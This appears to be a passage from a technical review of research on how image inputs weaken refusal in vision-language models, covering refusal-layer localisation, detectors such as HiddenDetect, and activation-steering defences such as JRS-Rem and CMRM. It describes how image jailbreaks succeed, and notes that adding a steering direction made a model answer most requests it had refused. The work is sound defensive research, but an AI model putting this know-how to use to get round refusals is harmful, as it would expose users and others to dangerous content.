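The interpretation is also doubtful, because the added vector comes from the harmful caption itself. The language model already refuses text about guns, so adding the vector from a gun caption to the image tokens gives it the harmful text by another route, and more frequent refusals are unsurprising. The experiment shows that harmful text information affects refusal more at the marked layers than elsewhere. It doesn't show that the image's own activations held the right meaning in the wrong place, which a correction without a caption would require. Adding the caption of a different harmful image and adding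 a harmless caption would be useful controls for separating these readings. The scoring is also a problem, because a model would score well even if the added vector had reduced its output to nonsense.

Xu and colleagues then built a training method that pulls image activations toward those of a caption at every layer. Its results are relevant to the diagnosis, but the evidence for which layers are involved has to come from the tests above.

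### When the method asks for the apology

Xu and colleagues' prompt instructs the model to answer "Sorry but I cannot..." if the input is toxic, and their algorithm then looks for the layer at which "sorry" and related words surge. The algorithm may partly be finding the layer at which the model carries out an instruction about wording. jeybird248 raises this objection in *Literature Review*, a blog post on the paper, and asks whether the same layers would appear for refusals without the word "sorry", such as "I can't help with that", a citation of policy or a refusal in another language. The blogger proposes repeating the analysis with several kinds of refusal and with a detector that does not depend on words, such as a small classifier trained on the activations.

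When researchers silenced Qwen3.5-9B's text neurons, the model lost stock phrases, which gives the objection some weight. A method based on apology words may therefore find where the wording of a refusal forms rather than where the refusal itself forms.

Xu and colleagues analysed only captions that the models refused. That makes sense for locating a working refusal, but two of the three models refused only a minority of captions, about a third for LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B and under a quarter for InstructBlip. The analysis cannot show whether the same layers react to a harmful caption that the model goes on to answer. If they do, the failure happens later, and a correction at the identified layers might act on a part that already works.

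### Refusal words in requests that the model answers

In *HiddenDetect* (ACL 2025), Jiang, Gao and colleagues studied cases where the model fails to refuse. They wanted to flag unsafe inputs before the model writes anything, so they needed a signal that is present even in those cases.

Like Xu and colleagues, they read each layer's last-token activation through the output vocabulary. Instead of looking for the moment when one word jumps, they give every layer a score for its overall resemblance to a list of refusal words. To build the list, they collected the model's responses to harmful image-and-text prompts and picked out the words that recur in refusals. They then looked at the five highest-scoring words at each layer on the same prompts and added any refusal-related word that was missing, repeating the step until few new words turned up. The result is a vector $r$ with one entry per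 vocabulary word, 1 for words on the list and 0 for all others. The score at layer $\ell$ is the cosine between $r$ and the layer's vocabulary scores:

$$F_\ell = \cos(h_\ell W, r).$$

The final list has 20 entries. Some are apologies, such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", but many others describe harm, such as "criminal", "deadly", "illegal" and "dangerous". So $F_\ell$ mixes recognising that a request is harmful with preparing to refuse it, which research on text models separates. Either signal is useful to a detector, but mixing them makes the score a less reliable guide to where refusal forms.

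To choose layers, Jiang and colleagues average $F_\ell$ over a few unsafe prompts and over a few safe ones and subtract:

$$F'_\ell = F^{\text{unsafe}}_\ell - F^{\text{safe}}_\ell .$$

The gap grows through the middle layers and shrinks toward the end, a decline the paper attributes to the model balancing safety against answering the user. The paper takes the gap at the final layer as a baseline, because many unsafe prompts get past the model there. The useful range runs from the first layer whose gap exceeds the baseline to the last layer whose gap does. If the gaps in a five-layer model were 0.002, 0.006, 0.009, 0.007 and 0.004 (invented figures), the range would run from the second layer to the fourth.

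In LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna-7B, whose decoder has 32 layers, the range was layers 16 to 29, counting from 0. Jiang and colleagues found it using six unsafe and six safe prompts, a very small sample for setting boundaries. They also projected activations for harmful typographic images and for ordinary image questions onto a plane that includes the refusal-word direction. The two kinds of input overlapped in early layers, began to separate by layer 10 and were furthest apart at layers 22 to 24. At the final layer, many harmful inputs scored lower for refusal than harmless ones. Harmful inputs can therefore be clearly distinguishable three quarters of the way through the decoder without this determining the answer.

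They checked the range by multiplying its layers' weights by a factor slightly above 1 and counting refusals of harmless requests that contained alarming words, each paired with a harmless image. Refusals rose from 33 to 47 with a factor of 1.1 and to 49 with 1.2. Scaling only layers 16–22 raised the count to 40 and 39, respectively, and scaling only layers 23–29 raised it to 43 and 44. They scaled no layers outside the range, so the test cannot show that scaling layers 2–15 would have had less effect.

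### A later peak when the request is indirect

Jiang and colleagues use the same range of layers for text and image inputs, but they report that the layer where the refusal signal peaks varies with the type of request. They compared four kinds of harmful request: direct text, direct text with a matching generated picture, indirect text written to avoid refusal, and an indirect request with a generated picture. Both direct forms had stronger refusal scores at all layers. The indirect forms scored lower in the early and middle layers and peaked later, and the form with the picture peaked latest. Attack success was higher for requests whose refusal signal peaked in later layers.

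In their explanation, an image acts as a kind of indirect phrasing. A model has to work out what an indirect request means before it can react to the harm in it. With an image, it must first combine the picture with the text, which uses up layers. By the time the combined meaning is clear, few layers remain in which a refusal could become more likely than an answer.

The account is plausible, but the four curves support only part of it. A direct request with a picture kept its strong refusal signal, so a picture alone did not remove it. Most of the delay came with the indirect wording, and the picture added to the delay. A correlation between late peaks and successful attacks also doesn't show that the delay causes the success, because requests that disguise their purpose well would both delay the signal and succeed more often. Strengthening the early signal while leaving the request unchanged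 would test the claim directly.

*Self-Aware Safety Augmentation* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion. It reports that the layers most concerned with safety come before the intermediate layers in which the model's understanding of the input is richest. If so, the model judges safety before it has understood the image. The proposed correction projects the richer activations back onto the earlier layers.

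### Detection figures

The detector computes the area under the curve of the scores $F_\ell$ over the chosen range of layers and flags the input if the area exceeds a threshold. The overview diagram in *HiddenDetect* illustrates this with five layer scores for a harmful request (−0.001, 0.010, 0.015, 0.020, 0.014) and five for a harmless one (−0.002, 0.005, 0.006, 0.007, 0.006). The areas are 0.0515 and 0.0200, so any threshold between them separates the two requests.

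Jiang and colleagues report the result as AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe input scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. They tested four sets of inputs. XSTest contains 250 safe and 200 unsafe text prompts. FigTxt combines the written instructions behind FigStep with harmless questions, FigImg contains FigStep's typographic images, and the fourth set is MM-SafetyBench.

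| Model | XSTest (text) | FigTxt (text) | MM-SafetyBench (images) | FigImg (images) | Average | GradSafe, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 0.868 | 0.976 | 0.997 | 0.846 | 0.922 | 0.798 |
| CogVLM | 0.834 | 0.962 | 0.991 | 0.823 | 0.903 | 0.776 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 0.762 | 0.866 | 0.910 | 0.764 | 0.826 | 0.721 |

HiddenDetect beat every other method in the table on every dataset. The strongest of the others, GradSafe, evaluates a prompt using the model's gradients, which measure how its output would change if its weights changed.

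The 0.997 result may partly reflect differences other than harm. For both image sets, the safe examples come from MM-Vet, a test of general abilities such as recognising objects and reading text. They differ from the unsafe examples in other ways, such as topic and layout, and a detector can use any of these differences to tell the two groups apart. FigTxt is a fairer comparison because half of its harmless questions copy the step-by-step format of the harmful ones.

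A separate test compared how well harm could be detected from the selected layers, from all layers, and from the layers outside the selected range. With the selected layers, AUROC was 0.925 on FigTxt, 0.830 on FigImg and 0.977 on MM-SafetyBench. It fell to 0.861, 0.640 and 0.960 with all layers, and to 0.630, 0.502 and 0.750 without the selected layers, so on FigImg the remaining layers did no better than chance. This is the best support for the range, but it doesn't establish whether the same layers produce the refusal. In an image encoder, Karamat and colleagues found that the most separable layers were poor places to intervene.

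### Layers as a fraction of depth

Layer 16 means one thing in a decoder of 28 layers and another in a decoder of 40. To compare models, one can divide the number of layers completed by the total. If layers count from 0 and the decoder has $N$ of them, the input has passed through

$$\frac{\ell + 1}{N}$$

of the decoder after layer $\ell$. For LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna-7B, layer 16 gives 17/32, or 53%. Papers that count from 1 need $\ell/N$ instead, a difference of about three points in a 32-layer model.

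*Diagnosing and Repairing Unsafe Channels in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found an earlier and narrower region in newer models. It blocked groups of layers and measured attack success on two safety benchmarks. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which has 28 decoder layers, attack success rose significantly when layers 12–14 were blocked. The paper also measured how well safe and unsafe inputs separate into clusters at each layer. The separation declines after layer 14, perhaps because deeper layers mix safety information with other information used for the task.

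*Dictionary Aligned Concept Control* (2026) steers three models of similar size at layers 15–19. It gives this range as roughly 50–70% of decoder depth so that it can also apply to decoders with more or fewer layers.

| Model | What the layers show | Layers | Share of depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Blocking them raises attack success | 12–14 of 28 | 43–54%, depending on the numbering |
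| LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna-7B | Refusal-word gap exceeds that of the final layer | 16–29 of 32 | 53–94% |
| LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna-7B | Clearest separation of harmful and harmless inputs | 22–24 of 32 | 72–78% |
| Three models of similar size | Chosen for steering | 15–19 | about 50–70% |

In every row, little happens in the first third of the decoder, but the methods measure different things. Blocking finds layers that the model needs in order to refuse, and these can come well before the layers where a refusal is easiest to read in words. Reading activations through the output vocabulary favours late layers, because activations resemble output words only near the output. A correction applied where separation is clearest could therefore come after the layers that the model needs in order to refuse.

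The layers where refusal forms do not carry over well between models, even when expressed as a fraction of depth. *When Safety Overrides Vision* (2026) compared each model's activations under a default prompt and under an instruction to put safety first, and measured the shift along the refusal direction at each layer. In Qwen3-VL, requests that the model declined moved steadily toward refusal from the middle layers onward, while requests that it answered stayed close to their default activations. LLaVA-1.6 showed the same pattern more weakly. In Phi-3-Vision, the shift was at first away from refusal and turned toward it only in the middle layers, and declined and answered requests overlapped at almost every layer. A layer range found in one of these models would be a poor guess for another, and in Phi-3-Vision the refusal direction may not separate declined from answered requests well at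 any depth.

Researchers also disagree about what goes wrong in the middle layers. Xu and colleagues see a mismatch between text and image activations. *Omni-Safety under Cross-Modality Conflict* (2026), which studied models that accept several kinds of input, found that the refusal signal collapses in intermediate layers when harmful inputs mix modalities, and traced this mainly to a shrinking refusal vector. Xu and colleagues compared captions and images using cosine similarity, which ignores length, so they could not have detected such shrinkage. Distinguishing the two explanations requires measuring how far an image moves an activation along the relevant direction, as well as whether the activation points the right way.

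## Measuring how image inputs depart from the text safety direction

Measuring how far an image moves an activation requires a reference activation for comparison. Deleting the image from the request doesn't give a suitable reference when the harm is in the picture. For example, "How do I make this product?" is dangerous beside a photograph of a bomb but means very little without it. Zou and colleagues therefore replaced each picture with a written description, so that the text-only input still contained the harm.

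### A written counterpart for every picture

The model under test wrote the descriptions itself, given the request, the image and the instruction "Based on the request, describe the image". The request plus this description is the text-only counterpart. If the description is good, the two inputs have the same meaning and differ only in whether part of it is given as an image or as text. Zou and colleagues recorded the last-token activations of both inputs at each layer of two early open models, LLaVA-1.5-7B and MiniGPT-4-7B.

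Zou and colleagues took 160 harmful requests from MM-SafetyBench, each with three images: a generated picture, the harmful keywords rendered as text, and the two combined. They used eight of the benchmark's 13 scenarios. The other five cover topics such as legal opinions and health advice, where the models mostly answer even text-only requests, so they would be useless for computing a safety direction. The 160 harmless inputs came from LLaVA's instruction data. Zou and colleagues made typographic versions of these too, so that a probe could not detect harm by detecting printed words.

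In the middle layers, probes trained and tested on text distinguished harmful from harmless inputs with about 90% accuracy. Probes trained and tested on the image versions reached about 65%, where guessing would give 50%. The text-trained probes were about 60% accurate on image inputs, mostly because they classified about 70% of the harmful inputs as safe. They also classified about 95% of the harmless inputs as safe.

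The two low figures mean different things. Suppose that, in the invented model from earlier, an image adds $(5, 0)$ to harmless and harmful activations alike. The harmless average becomes $(9, 1)$ and the harmful one $(6, 5)$. They score 27.5 and 2.5, so the old probe classifies both as harmless. But changing the probe's constant from 4.5 to −10.5 gives scores of 12.5 and −12.5, which separates them as well as before. A text-trained probe can therefore fail on images because the activations have shifted, even if the model still encodes harm. Only the 65% figure suggests that harmful and harmless image inputs are mixed together.

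That figure comes from a fairly small experiment. Each class had 128 training requests in three versions, which makes 768 training examples across the two classes, while each activation has 4,096 numbers. The test set had 32 requests per class. Text probes did well with the same amount of data, so the small sample can't be the whole explanation. It may still matter if the image inputs encode harm in a way that takes more examples to learn.

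### The cosine between the image's shift and the safety direction

Next, Zou and colleagues averaged the difference between each image input and its counterpart. For $n$ requests $q_i$, the modality shift at layer $\ell$ is

$$m^\ell = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[h^\ell(q_i, \text{image}_i) - h^\ell(q_i, \text{caption}_i)\right].$$

They then took its cosine with the text safety direction, $\cos(m^\ell, s^\ell)$. Since $s^\ell$ points from harmful to harmless, a positive value means the image moved the activations towards those of harmless text.

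The cosine was above 0.7 for harmful requests that the model answered and below 0.2 for those it refused. Both values are far above what random vectors would give in 4,096 dimensions, so the difference between them matters more. Zou and colleagues describe a positive correlation between the cosine and attack success, but their chart compares four groups of inputs rather than individual requests. Two of the groups have attack success rates of 100% and 0% by definition, because they sorted the requests by whether the attack succeeded.

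A cosine computed from averages can also be much higher than the cosine for a typical request. Suppose $s = (3, -4)$ and two images cause shifts of $(7, -1)$ and $(-1, -7)$. Each shift has a cosine of 0.71 with $s$, but their average is $(3, -4)$, which has a cosine of exactly 1 because the differences between the shifts cancel out. A group value above 0.7 can therefore occur even when alignment is much weaker in each request, and it doesn't measure the length of the shift.

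The type of image may account for part of the gap between answered and refused requests. LLaVA-1.5-7B's attack success rate, averaged over the eight scenarios, is about 22% for text, 18% for generated pictures, and 53% for both typographic images and pictures combined with type. On average, the printed keywords weakened refusal and the generated pictures did not, so the answered group must contain a large share of typographic images. Its higher cosine could partly reflect what printed words do to activations. Computing cosines separately for each image type would settle this.

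Zou and colleagues attached a blank image to the harmful text counterparts, captions included, and the shift still had a positive cosine with $s$. Because all the harm was in the text, this result doesn't depend on the model understanding a picture. Yin and colleagues found something similar with a harmless image. The shift it caused was partly aligned with their text-derived direction, with a positive cosine in all 15 settings they tested.

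Zou and colleagues also applied the measurement to a defensive prompt, an added instruction to check the input for harm before answering. The prompt moved activations towards the harmful side in most layers, for both harmful and harmless inputs. So $s$ changes with warnings as well as images, as expected, and the shift on harmless inputs is consistent with the tendency of such prompts to cause over-refusal.

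### When the harmful words stay in the request

Wei and colleagues studied inputs whose harm is in the text, so they could delete the image and use the remaining text for comparison. They used 7,290 openly harmful inputs from HADES and MM-SafetyBench and 3,000 harmless ones from LLaVA's instruction data. They tested LLaVA-1.5-7B, ShareGPT4V-7B and InternVL-Chat-19B, and compared three groups: harmless inputs, harmful inputs the model refused, and harmful inputs it answered.

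Principal component analysis finds the directions along which a set of activations varies most. At layer 19 of LLaVA-1.5-7B, the first direction separated harmless from harmful inputs, and the second separated the harmful inputs that the model refused from those it answered. Linear probes trained to distinguish these three groups were almost perfect in the middle and deep layers. The answered harmful inputs formed their own cluster, whereas they should lie among the harmless inputs if an image made the model represent harmful requests as harmless. Wei and colleagues conclude that the model detects the harm but fails to refuse.

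The near-perfect probe results are weaker evidence of recognition than they seem, because a probe could separate the harmful and harmless inputs by image style or question format. The harmful inputs include generated pictures and typographic images, while the harmless set is described only as a random sample of ordinary instruction data. Zou and colleagues partly controlled for this by making typographic versions of their harmless inputs, and their probes did much worse.

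The separation of refused from answered inputs has a similar problem. Wei and colleagues used all of MM-SafetyBench, including the legal, financial and health questions that Zou and colleagues left out. LLaVA-1.5-7B answers most of those with or without an image, so the "answered" cluster may partly consist of these professional-advice questions.

They also found safety warnings in a substantial share of harmful answers, which they take as a sign of recognition. Some of the phrases they searched for, such as "illegal" and "unethical", are good evidence of this, but others, including "please note that" and "it is important to note", are common in ordinary answers about health or money. Counting the same phrases in answers to harmless questions would show how much of that share reflects recognition.

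### Subtracting the movement towards an answer

The next part of the study is more convincing, because Wei and colleagues changed the activations and counted what happened. They defined a direction from refused to answered inputs, scaled to length 1:

$$d^\ell = \frac{\mu^\ell_{\text{answered}} - \mu^\ell_{\text{refused}}}{\|\mu^\ell_{\text{answered}} - \mu^\ell_{\text{refused}}\|}.$$

This is a refusal direction with its sign reversed, computed from image inputs. It was estimated from just 50 answered and 50 refused HADES examples, each given the same label by all three scoring methods. HADES covers animal harm, financial harm, privacy, self-harm and violence, so the professional-advice questions do not affect the direction.

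For each input, the amount of movement towards answering is

$$a^\ell = \left[h^\ell(q, \text{image}) - h^\ell(q)\right] \cdot d^\ell .$$

Dividing $a^\ell$ by the length of the whole shift gives its cosine with $d^\ell$. The cosine tended to be above 0.3 for answered inputs and below 0.1 for harmless ones. Their defence, JRS-Rem, uses a threshold between the two. At the first step of writing the answer, if the cosine at a layer exceeds 0.2, it subtracts the movement from the last token's activation:

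$$\hat h^\ell = h^\ell - a^\ell d^\ell .$$

In the invented model, an image shifts an activation by $(5, 0)$. The part of this shift along $s = (3, -4)$ is $(1.8, -2.4)$. Suppose $d = (0.8, 0.6)$, which is at right angles to $s$. Then $a = 4$, the cosine is 0.8, and JRS-Rem subtracts $(3.2, 2.4)$, which is the part that a correction along $s$ would leave in place. Real directions are unlikely to be this far apart, but the example shows that two corrections meant to remove the harmful part of the shift can remove completely different parts, depending on the direction they use.

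The table gives attack success rates in percent on openly harmful requests, with images that combine a generated picture and printed keywords.

| Model | HADES, no defence | HADES, JRS-Rem | MM-SafetyBench, no defence | MM-SafetyBench, JRS-Rem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 84.9 | 12.4 | 81.4 | 11.7 |
| ShareGPT4V-7B | 71.7 | 2.1 | 73.1 | 5.1 |
| InternVL-Chat-19B | 31.7 | 6.1 | 73.1 | 5.7 |
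| Qwen2-VL-7B | 14.9 | 2.8 | 20.6 | 3.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 11.1 | 2.0 | 17.4 | 4.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 2.4 | 0.9 | 6.0 | 2.9 |

Two controls on LLaVA-1.5-7B support a causal role for $d$. Subtracting a component of the same size along a random direction left attack success on HADES at 84.2%. Adding a shift along $d$ made the model give harmful answers to 68–80% of the requests it had refused, compared with at most 1.6% for a random direction. The direction also seems to generalize. Directions computed from MM-SafetyBench and RedTeam2K, another set of harmful requests, gave attack success rates within 1.7 points of the original, and directions computed from one HADES category worked on the other four.

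JRS-Rem had little effect on LLaVA-1.5-7B's performance on harmless questions. Its MM-Vet score fell from 32.1 to 31.6, and its ScienceQA and MME scores did not change. This depends largely on the threshold, since setting it to zero lowered ScienceQA accuracy from 64.0% to 59.3%. These benchmarks consist of ordinary questions about pictures, and harmless requests that merely sound alarming would be a harder test. Wei and colleagues count a response as harmful only if at least two of their three methods classify it that way, so a garbled reply to a harmful request would probably count as a successful defence.

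JRS-Rem cannot help with text-only attacks, because there is no image shift to subtract. Wei and colleagues also attacked it with an image patch optimised with full knowledge of the defence. On 100 requests, the highest attack success rate was 14%, compared with 12% for a patch optimised without regard to the defence. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one kind of attack on one model.

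On the HADES versions of requests whose harm is only in the image, JRS-Rem reduced attack success from 67.0% to 35.3% for LLaVA-1.5-7B and from 66.8% to 9.2% for ShareGPT4V-7B. This is surprising because the question is harmless without the image, so the method might have been expected to push the model towards answering. A possible reason is that JRS-Rem removes only the movement along $d$ and keeps the rest of the image's effect, including what the picture shows. If so, the model could still react to the harmful content, which supports the idea that it had encoded some of that content.

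### Harmful video with harmful or harmless words

Video models allow a more direct comparison of harmful visual input with harmful text. *V-DEAL* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested six open models that accept video, all newer than LLaVA-1.5, on eight frames from each of 5,020 harmful videos. The researchers paired each video with a harmful and a harmless question on the same topic, and also tested both questions without the video.

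When the video was harmful, replacing a harmful question with a harmless one lowered the average refusal rate from 53.1% to 14.2% and raised average attack success from 35.8% to 48.3%. Some of the drop in refusals is appropriate, because a harmless question about a disturbing video often deserves an answer. The failure is the rise in harmful answers, which occurred in all six models except MiniCPM-V-4.5.

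Poor understanding of the videos doesn't seem to be the main cause. The models identified basic facts, such as the setting and whether a weapon was visible, with 81–96% accuracy. On a subset of 300 videos, 1,619 of the models' 1,800 accounts of the harmful intent at least partly matched a reference. But a model that can identify the harm when asked about it may not identify it when answering another question.

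To measure the internal tendency to refuse, they computed a refusal direction at each layer from a separate set of refused and non-refused inputs, taken from XSTest and MM-SafetyBench. They scored each input by its projection onto this direction, averaged over the four layers that best separated the two groups. The table gives the mean scores. Scales differ between models, so scores are comparable only within a row.

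| Model | Harmful question, no video | Harmless question, no video | Harmful question, harmful video | Harmless question, harmful video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 0.08 | −0.06 | −0.09 | −0.15 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.01 | −0.11 | −0.12 | −0.13 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 41.97 | −8.13 | 49.25 | 10.79 |
| MiniCPM-V-4.5 | 23.94 | 4.16 | 16.95 | 9.72 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 3.69 | −19.29 | 30.15 | −0.16 |
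| InternVideo2.5-8B | 30.88 | 18.17 | 27.27 | 20.70 |

In all six models, a harmful video with a harmless question scored lower than a harmful question on its own. In four of them, adding the harmful video to the harmless question raised the score by 2.5 to 19 points. Replacing the harmless question with the harmful one, with no video, raised it more, by 12.7 to 50 points. In the two Qwen models, adding the video lowered the score slightly.

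These comparisons lack a control for the effect of the video itself. Adding a harmful video adds both harmful content and a video, and the video alone could have an effect in either direction. In InternVL3.5-8B, adding the harmful video to the harmful question raised the score from 3.69 to 30.15, yet the refusal rate fell from 82.7% to 53.1%. The score therefore seems to be an unreliable guide to refusal when only one of the inputs has a video. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026) finds that image activations align with a text refusal direction whether or not the image is harmful, which may explain the mismatch.

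The last two columns avoid this difficulty because both inputs contain the same video. The score was lower with the harmless question in every model, although the difference was tiny for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. This suggests that harmful words add to the refusal signal even when the video already shows the harm. Measuring how much signal the harm in a video produces by itself would require harmless videos with the same questions.

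Zhang, Fu and colleagues tested whether their direction carries over to video. It separated refused from other responses to video inputs with an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.96. Random directions were a strong baseline, with the best 5% scoring above a cutoff that ranged from 0.75 to 0.83 across models. The result was weakest for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, where the refusal direction scored 0.85 and the random cutoff was 0.80. The layers they selected for that model were 23–26 of 28, well after layers 12–14, where blocking raised attack success in an earlier study. A weak signal that late in the decoder may result from a failure in earlier layers.

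Average attack success fell from 48.3% to 0.8% when the models were instructed to summarise the visual evidence and consider it in deciding whether to refuse. This fits the idea that the models had the information but did not use it. However, the test contained only harmful videos, and InternVideo2.5-8B refused 99% of them, so an instruction that made models refuse nearly everything would have done just as well.

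### Why the measurements disagree

Zou and colleagues found harmful and harmless image inputs mixed together, while Wei and colleagues found them separate. Model age cannot explain the disagreement, because both groups studied LLaVA-1.5-7B. However, measurements on this model describe a failure that the newer Qwen3-VL-8B mostly doesn't have on HADES requests, where attack success before any defence was 84.9% for LLaVA-1.5-7B and 2.4% for Qwen3-VL-8B.

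The location of the harm may be a better explanation. Zou and colleagues' requests were harmless without the picture, so their probes had to find the harm in whatever the model had extracted from the image. Wei and colleagues' requests stated the harm in words, which remained when the image was added. Both findings can be true if the model encodes harm well from text but poorly from images. The video results are consistent with this, as models refused far less when only the video was harmful. But Zou and colleagues also found that a blank image can move openly harmful text towards the harmless side, which the location of the harm does not explain.

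The two groups also measured shifts along different directions. Zou and colleagues' $s$ separates harmless from harmful text, so a shift along it looks like a change in how harmful the request appears. Wei and colleagues' $d$ separates harmful inputs that were answered from harmful inputs that were refused, so a shift along it looks like a change in the decision to refuse. If the two directions were nearly parallel in a given layer, the same image effect would show up in both measurements, and one group would describe it as a change in apparent harm while the other described it as a change in the decision. *HARC* (2026) gives some reason to expect this at certain depths. In Llama-3.1-8B, a text-only model, the harmfulness and refusal directions were most similar around layer 12 and became less similar in the late layers. A measurement in the middle of the decoder might therefore not distinguish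 a failure to recognise harm from a failure to refuse.

Wei and colleagues tested ShiftDC, Zou and colleagues' correction based on $s$, on the same HADES inputs to LLaVA-1.5-7B, and attack success fell only from 84.9% to 72.9%. This suggests that $d$ matters more than $s$ for openly harmful requests, although a competing group's implementation may understate how well ShiftDC works.

Even a perfect probe does not show whether the model uses the information the probe detects. *Compositional Unalignment* cites work in which intervening along directions taken from probes had no effect on refusal. Wei and colleagues' interventions show that $d$ affects refusal, but they did not run the same test on the direction that separates harmful from harmless inputs. Their interventions therefore give causal support for "fail to refuse", but the evidence for "recognise" comes from the probes and the warnings.

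An experiment that crossed the two designs could separate these explanations. It would use matched harmful and harmless requests, each in two versions, with the content that makes the request harmful or harmless in the text in one and only in the image in the other. Both versions would use the same mix of image styles. Training probes on one version and testing them on the other would show whether the model encodes harm the same way in both. Moving activations along the harmfulness direction while holding the component along $d$ fixed would then show whether recognising harm affects the answer.

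## Subtracting the image's effect at chosen layers

If an image pushes a harmful request's activation towards the harmless side, one repair is to push it back while the model runs. Three methods do this without changing the model's weights. CMRM subtracts an estimate of the image's whole effect. ShiftDC subtracts only the part of that effect that lies along the text safety direction. VLM-Guard removes the part of the activation that lies along a harm-related direction found with text, without estimating the image's effect.

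Another invented example shows the differences. At some layer, the text safety direction is $s = (2, 0)$, so the first number in an activation measures how harmless the request looks, with zero as the boundary between harmful and harmless. The second number represents something unrelated to harm, such as what the picture shows. A harmful request has the activation $(-1, 1)$ as text and $(1, 3)$ with its image. The modality shift is therefore $(2, 2)$, which moves the request across the boundary. A good correction would bring the first number back below zero and leave the second at 3.

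### CMRM: subtracting the whole shift

Liu, Shang and colleagues (2024), in *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models*, introduced CMRM, short for Cross-Modality Representation Manipulation. They assume that the activation for a text $x$ with an image $I$ is an ideal activation $h^*$ plus some multiple of the shift that any image would cause:

$$h(x, I) = h^*(x, I) + \alpha\,\left[h(x, I_0) - h(x)\right].$$

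Here $I_0$ is a meaningless image that carries no visual information, and $\alpha$ is the strength of the shift. Solving for the ideal activation gives the correction:

$$h^*(x, I) = h(x, I) + \alpha\,\left[h(x) - h(x, I_0)\right].$$

Suppose the meaningless image has the same effect as the real one, so that $h(x, I_0) = (1, 3)$. With $\alpha = 1$, the corrected activation is $(1, 3) + (-1, 1) - (1, 3) = (-1, 1)$. This is the text-only activation, so the model should refuse again, but the last token has also lost everything the real image contributed at that layer. If the meaningless image instead moved the activation to $(1, 1.5)$, the correction would give $(-1, 2.5)$ and keep most of the real image's contribution. The method works as intended only if $I_0$ reproduces the effect of having an image but none of the effect of the real image's content. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, even the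 colour of a blank canvas could change refusal, so the choice of $I_0$ could matter a lot.

The subtraction has two versions. The per-input version computes $h(x) - h(x, I_0)$ for each request, which takes two extra passes through the model, neither of which generates an answer. The dataset version computes one vector per layer in advance from anchor examples, which were a fifth of each harmful test set plus some ordinary visual questions.

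Liu and colleagues define the dataset vector as the first principal component of the individual differences, which is the direction along which they vary most. This direction can be very different from their average. If three requests had shifts of $(2.5, 1.5)$, $(2, 2)$ and $(1.5, 2.5)$, the average would be $(2, 2)$, but the shifts would vary only along $(1, -1)$, at right angles to the average. Principal component analysis usually subtracts the average first, so here it would return a vector that does nothing to undo the average shift. That vector would also have length 1 and an arbitrary sign. The method's results suggest that the working version keeps the average in some form, but the published formula doesn't make this clear.

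The paper's derivation adds the text-minus-image difference, but its final formula subtracts it. As written, the formula moves $(1, 3)$ to $(3, 5)$, further into the harmless region, so reimplementations should follow the derivation.

### What CMRM achieves, by strength and by layer

Liu and colleagues ran their tests on two sets of openly harmful text requests paired with harmless photographs. VLSafe has 1,110 such pairs. JailbreakLLMs has 330 prompts written to get around refusal, which they paired with everyday photographs. The table gives the percentage of responses that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct judged unsafe.

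| Model | Test set | Text only | With image | CMRM, dataset vector | CMRM, per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | VLSafe | 1.91 | 61.53 | 5.41 | 3.15 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | JailbreakLLMs | 12.73 | 21.52 | 8.33 | 4.55 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | VLSafe | 0.68 | 31.80 | 4.95 | 0.79 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | JailbreakLLMs | 3.03 | 12.42 | 4.92 | 3.03 |
| ShareGPT4V | VLSafe | 4.13 | 57.09 | 1.91 | 1.46 |
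| ShareGPT4V | JailbreakLLMs | 10.23 | 19.32 | 3.79 | 1.14 |

These drops are large, in places suspiciously so. A correction that only undid the image's effect should return the unsafe rate to the text-only level. In ShareGPT4V, both versions bring the rate well below that level on both test sets, even when the text-only input includes a caption of the image. The edit must therefore also be making the model either more likely to refuse or less coherent.

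Liu and colleagues varied the strength of the dataset version from 0.7 to 1.2. On VLSafe, ShareGPT4V's unsafe rate fell sharply between 0.7 and 0.9 and settled at about 2% at 1.0. All the rates in their chart are roughly between 2% and 16%, so most of the drop from the uncorrected VLSafe rates had already happened at 0.7. Liu and colleagues recommend a strength of 1.0. Higher strengths sometimes lowered the rate further but tended to make the answers less useful.

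Their sample answers show failures that the unsafe rate doesn't measure. The request was for ways to injure other people with skis, accompanied by a photograph of a skier. Without correction, LLaVA-1.5-7B gave advice on causing collisions. The dataset version gave general remarks on skiing safely at strength 1.0 and replied only "I am not sure about something" at 2.0. The per-input version clearly refused at 0.7, but at 1.0 it only apologised and failed to understand the question. A judge that sorts responses into safe and unsafe would probably count both that apology and "I am not sure about something" as safe. One example doesn't show how common such replies are, but the setting with the lowest unsafe rate may not be the best.

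Subtracting the image's effect slightly reduced accuracy on harmless questions. LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy on ScienceQA fell from 68.0% to 65.9% with the dataset vector and to 66.1% with the per-input vector. LLaVA-1.5-13B's scores hardly changed.

CMRM edits the last token's activation at every layer. Liu and colleagues picked this setting by trying seven ranges of layers on VLSafe, which is also one of the test sets.

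| Layers edited (of 32) | ShareGPT4V, unsafe % | LLaVA-1.5-7B, unsafe % |
|---|---|---|
| 1–32 | 1.91 | 4.32 |
| 2–32 | 2.25 | 4.50 |
| 3–32 | 2.69 | 4.68 |
| 1–31 | 2.14 | 5.41 |
| 1–30 | 3.23 | 5.77 |
| 4–28 | 2.25 | 10.18 |
| 5–24 | 3.49 | 16.94 |

They call these encoder layers, but LLaVA-1.5's image encoder has only 24 layers, so they must mean the decoder. They conclude that editing all layers is essential. But in ShareGPT4V, editing the narrowest range of layers works nearly as well as editing the full range, and no range covers only the middle layers, where other studies locate refusal.

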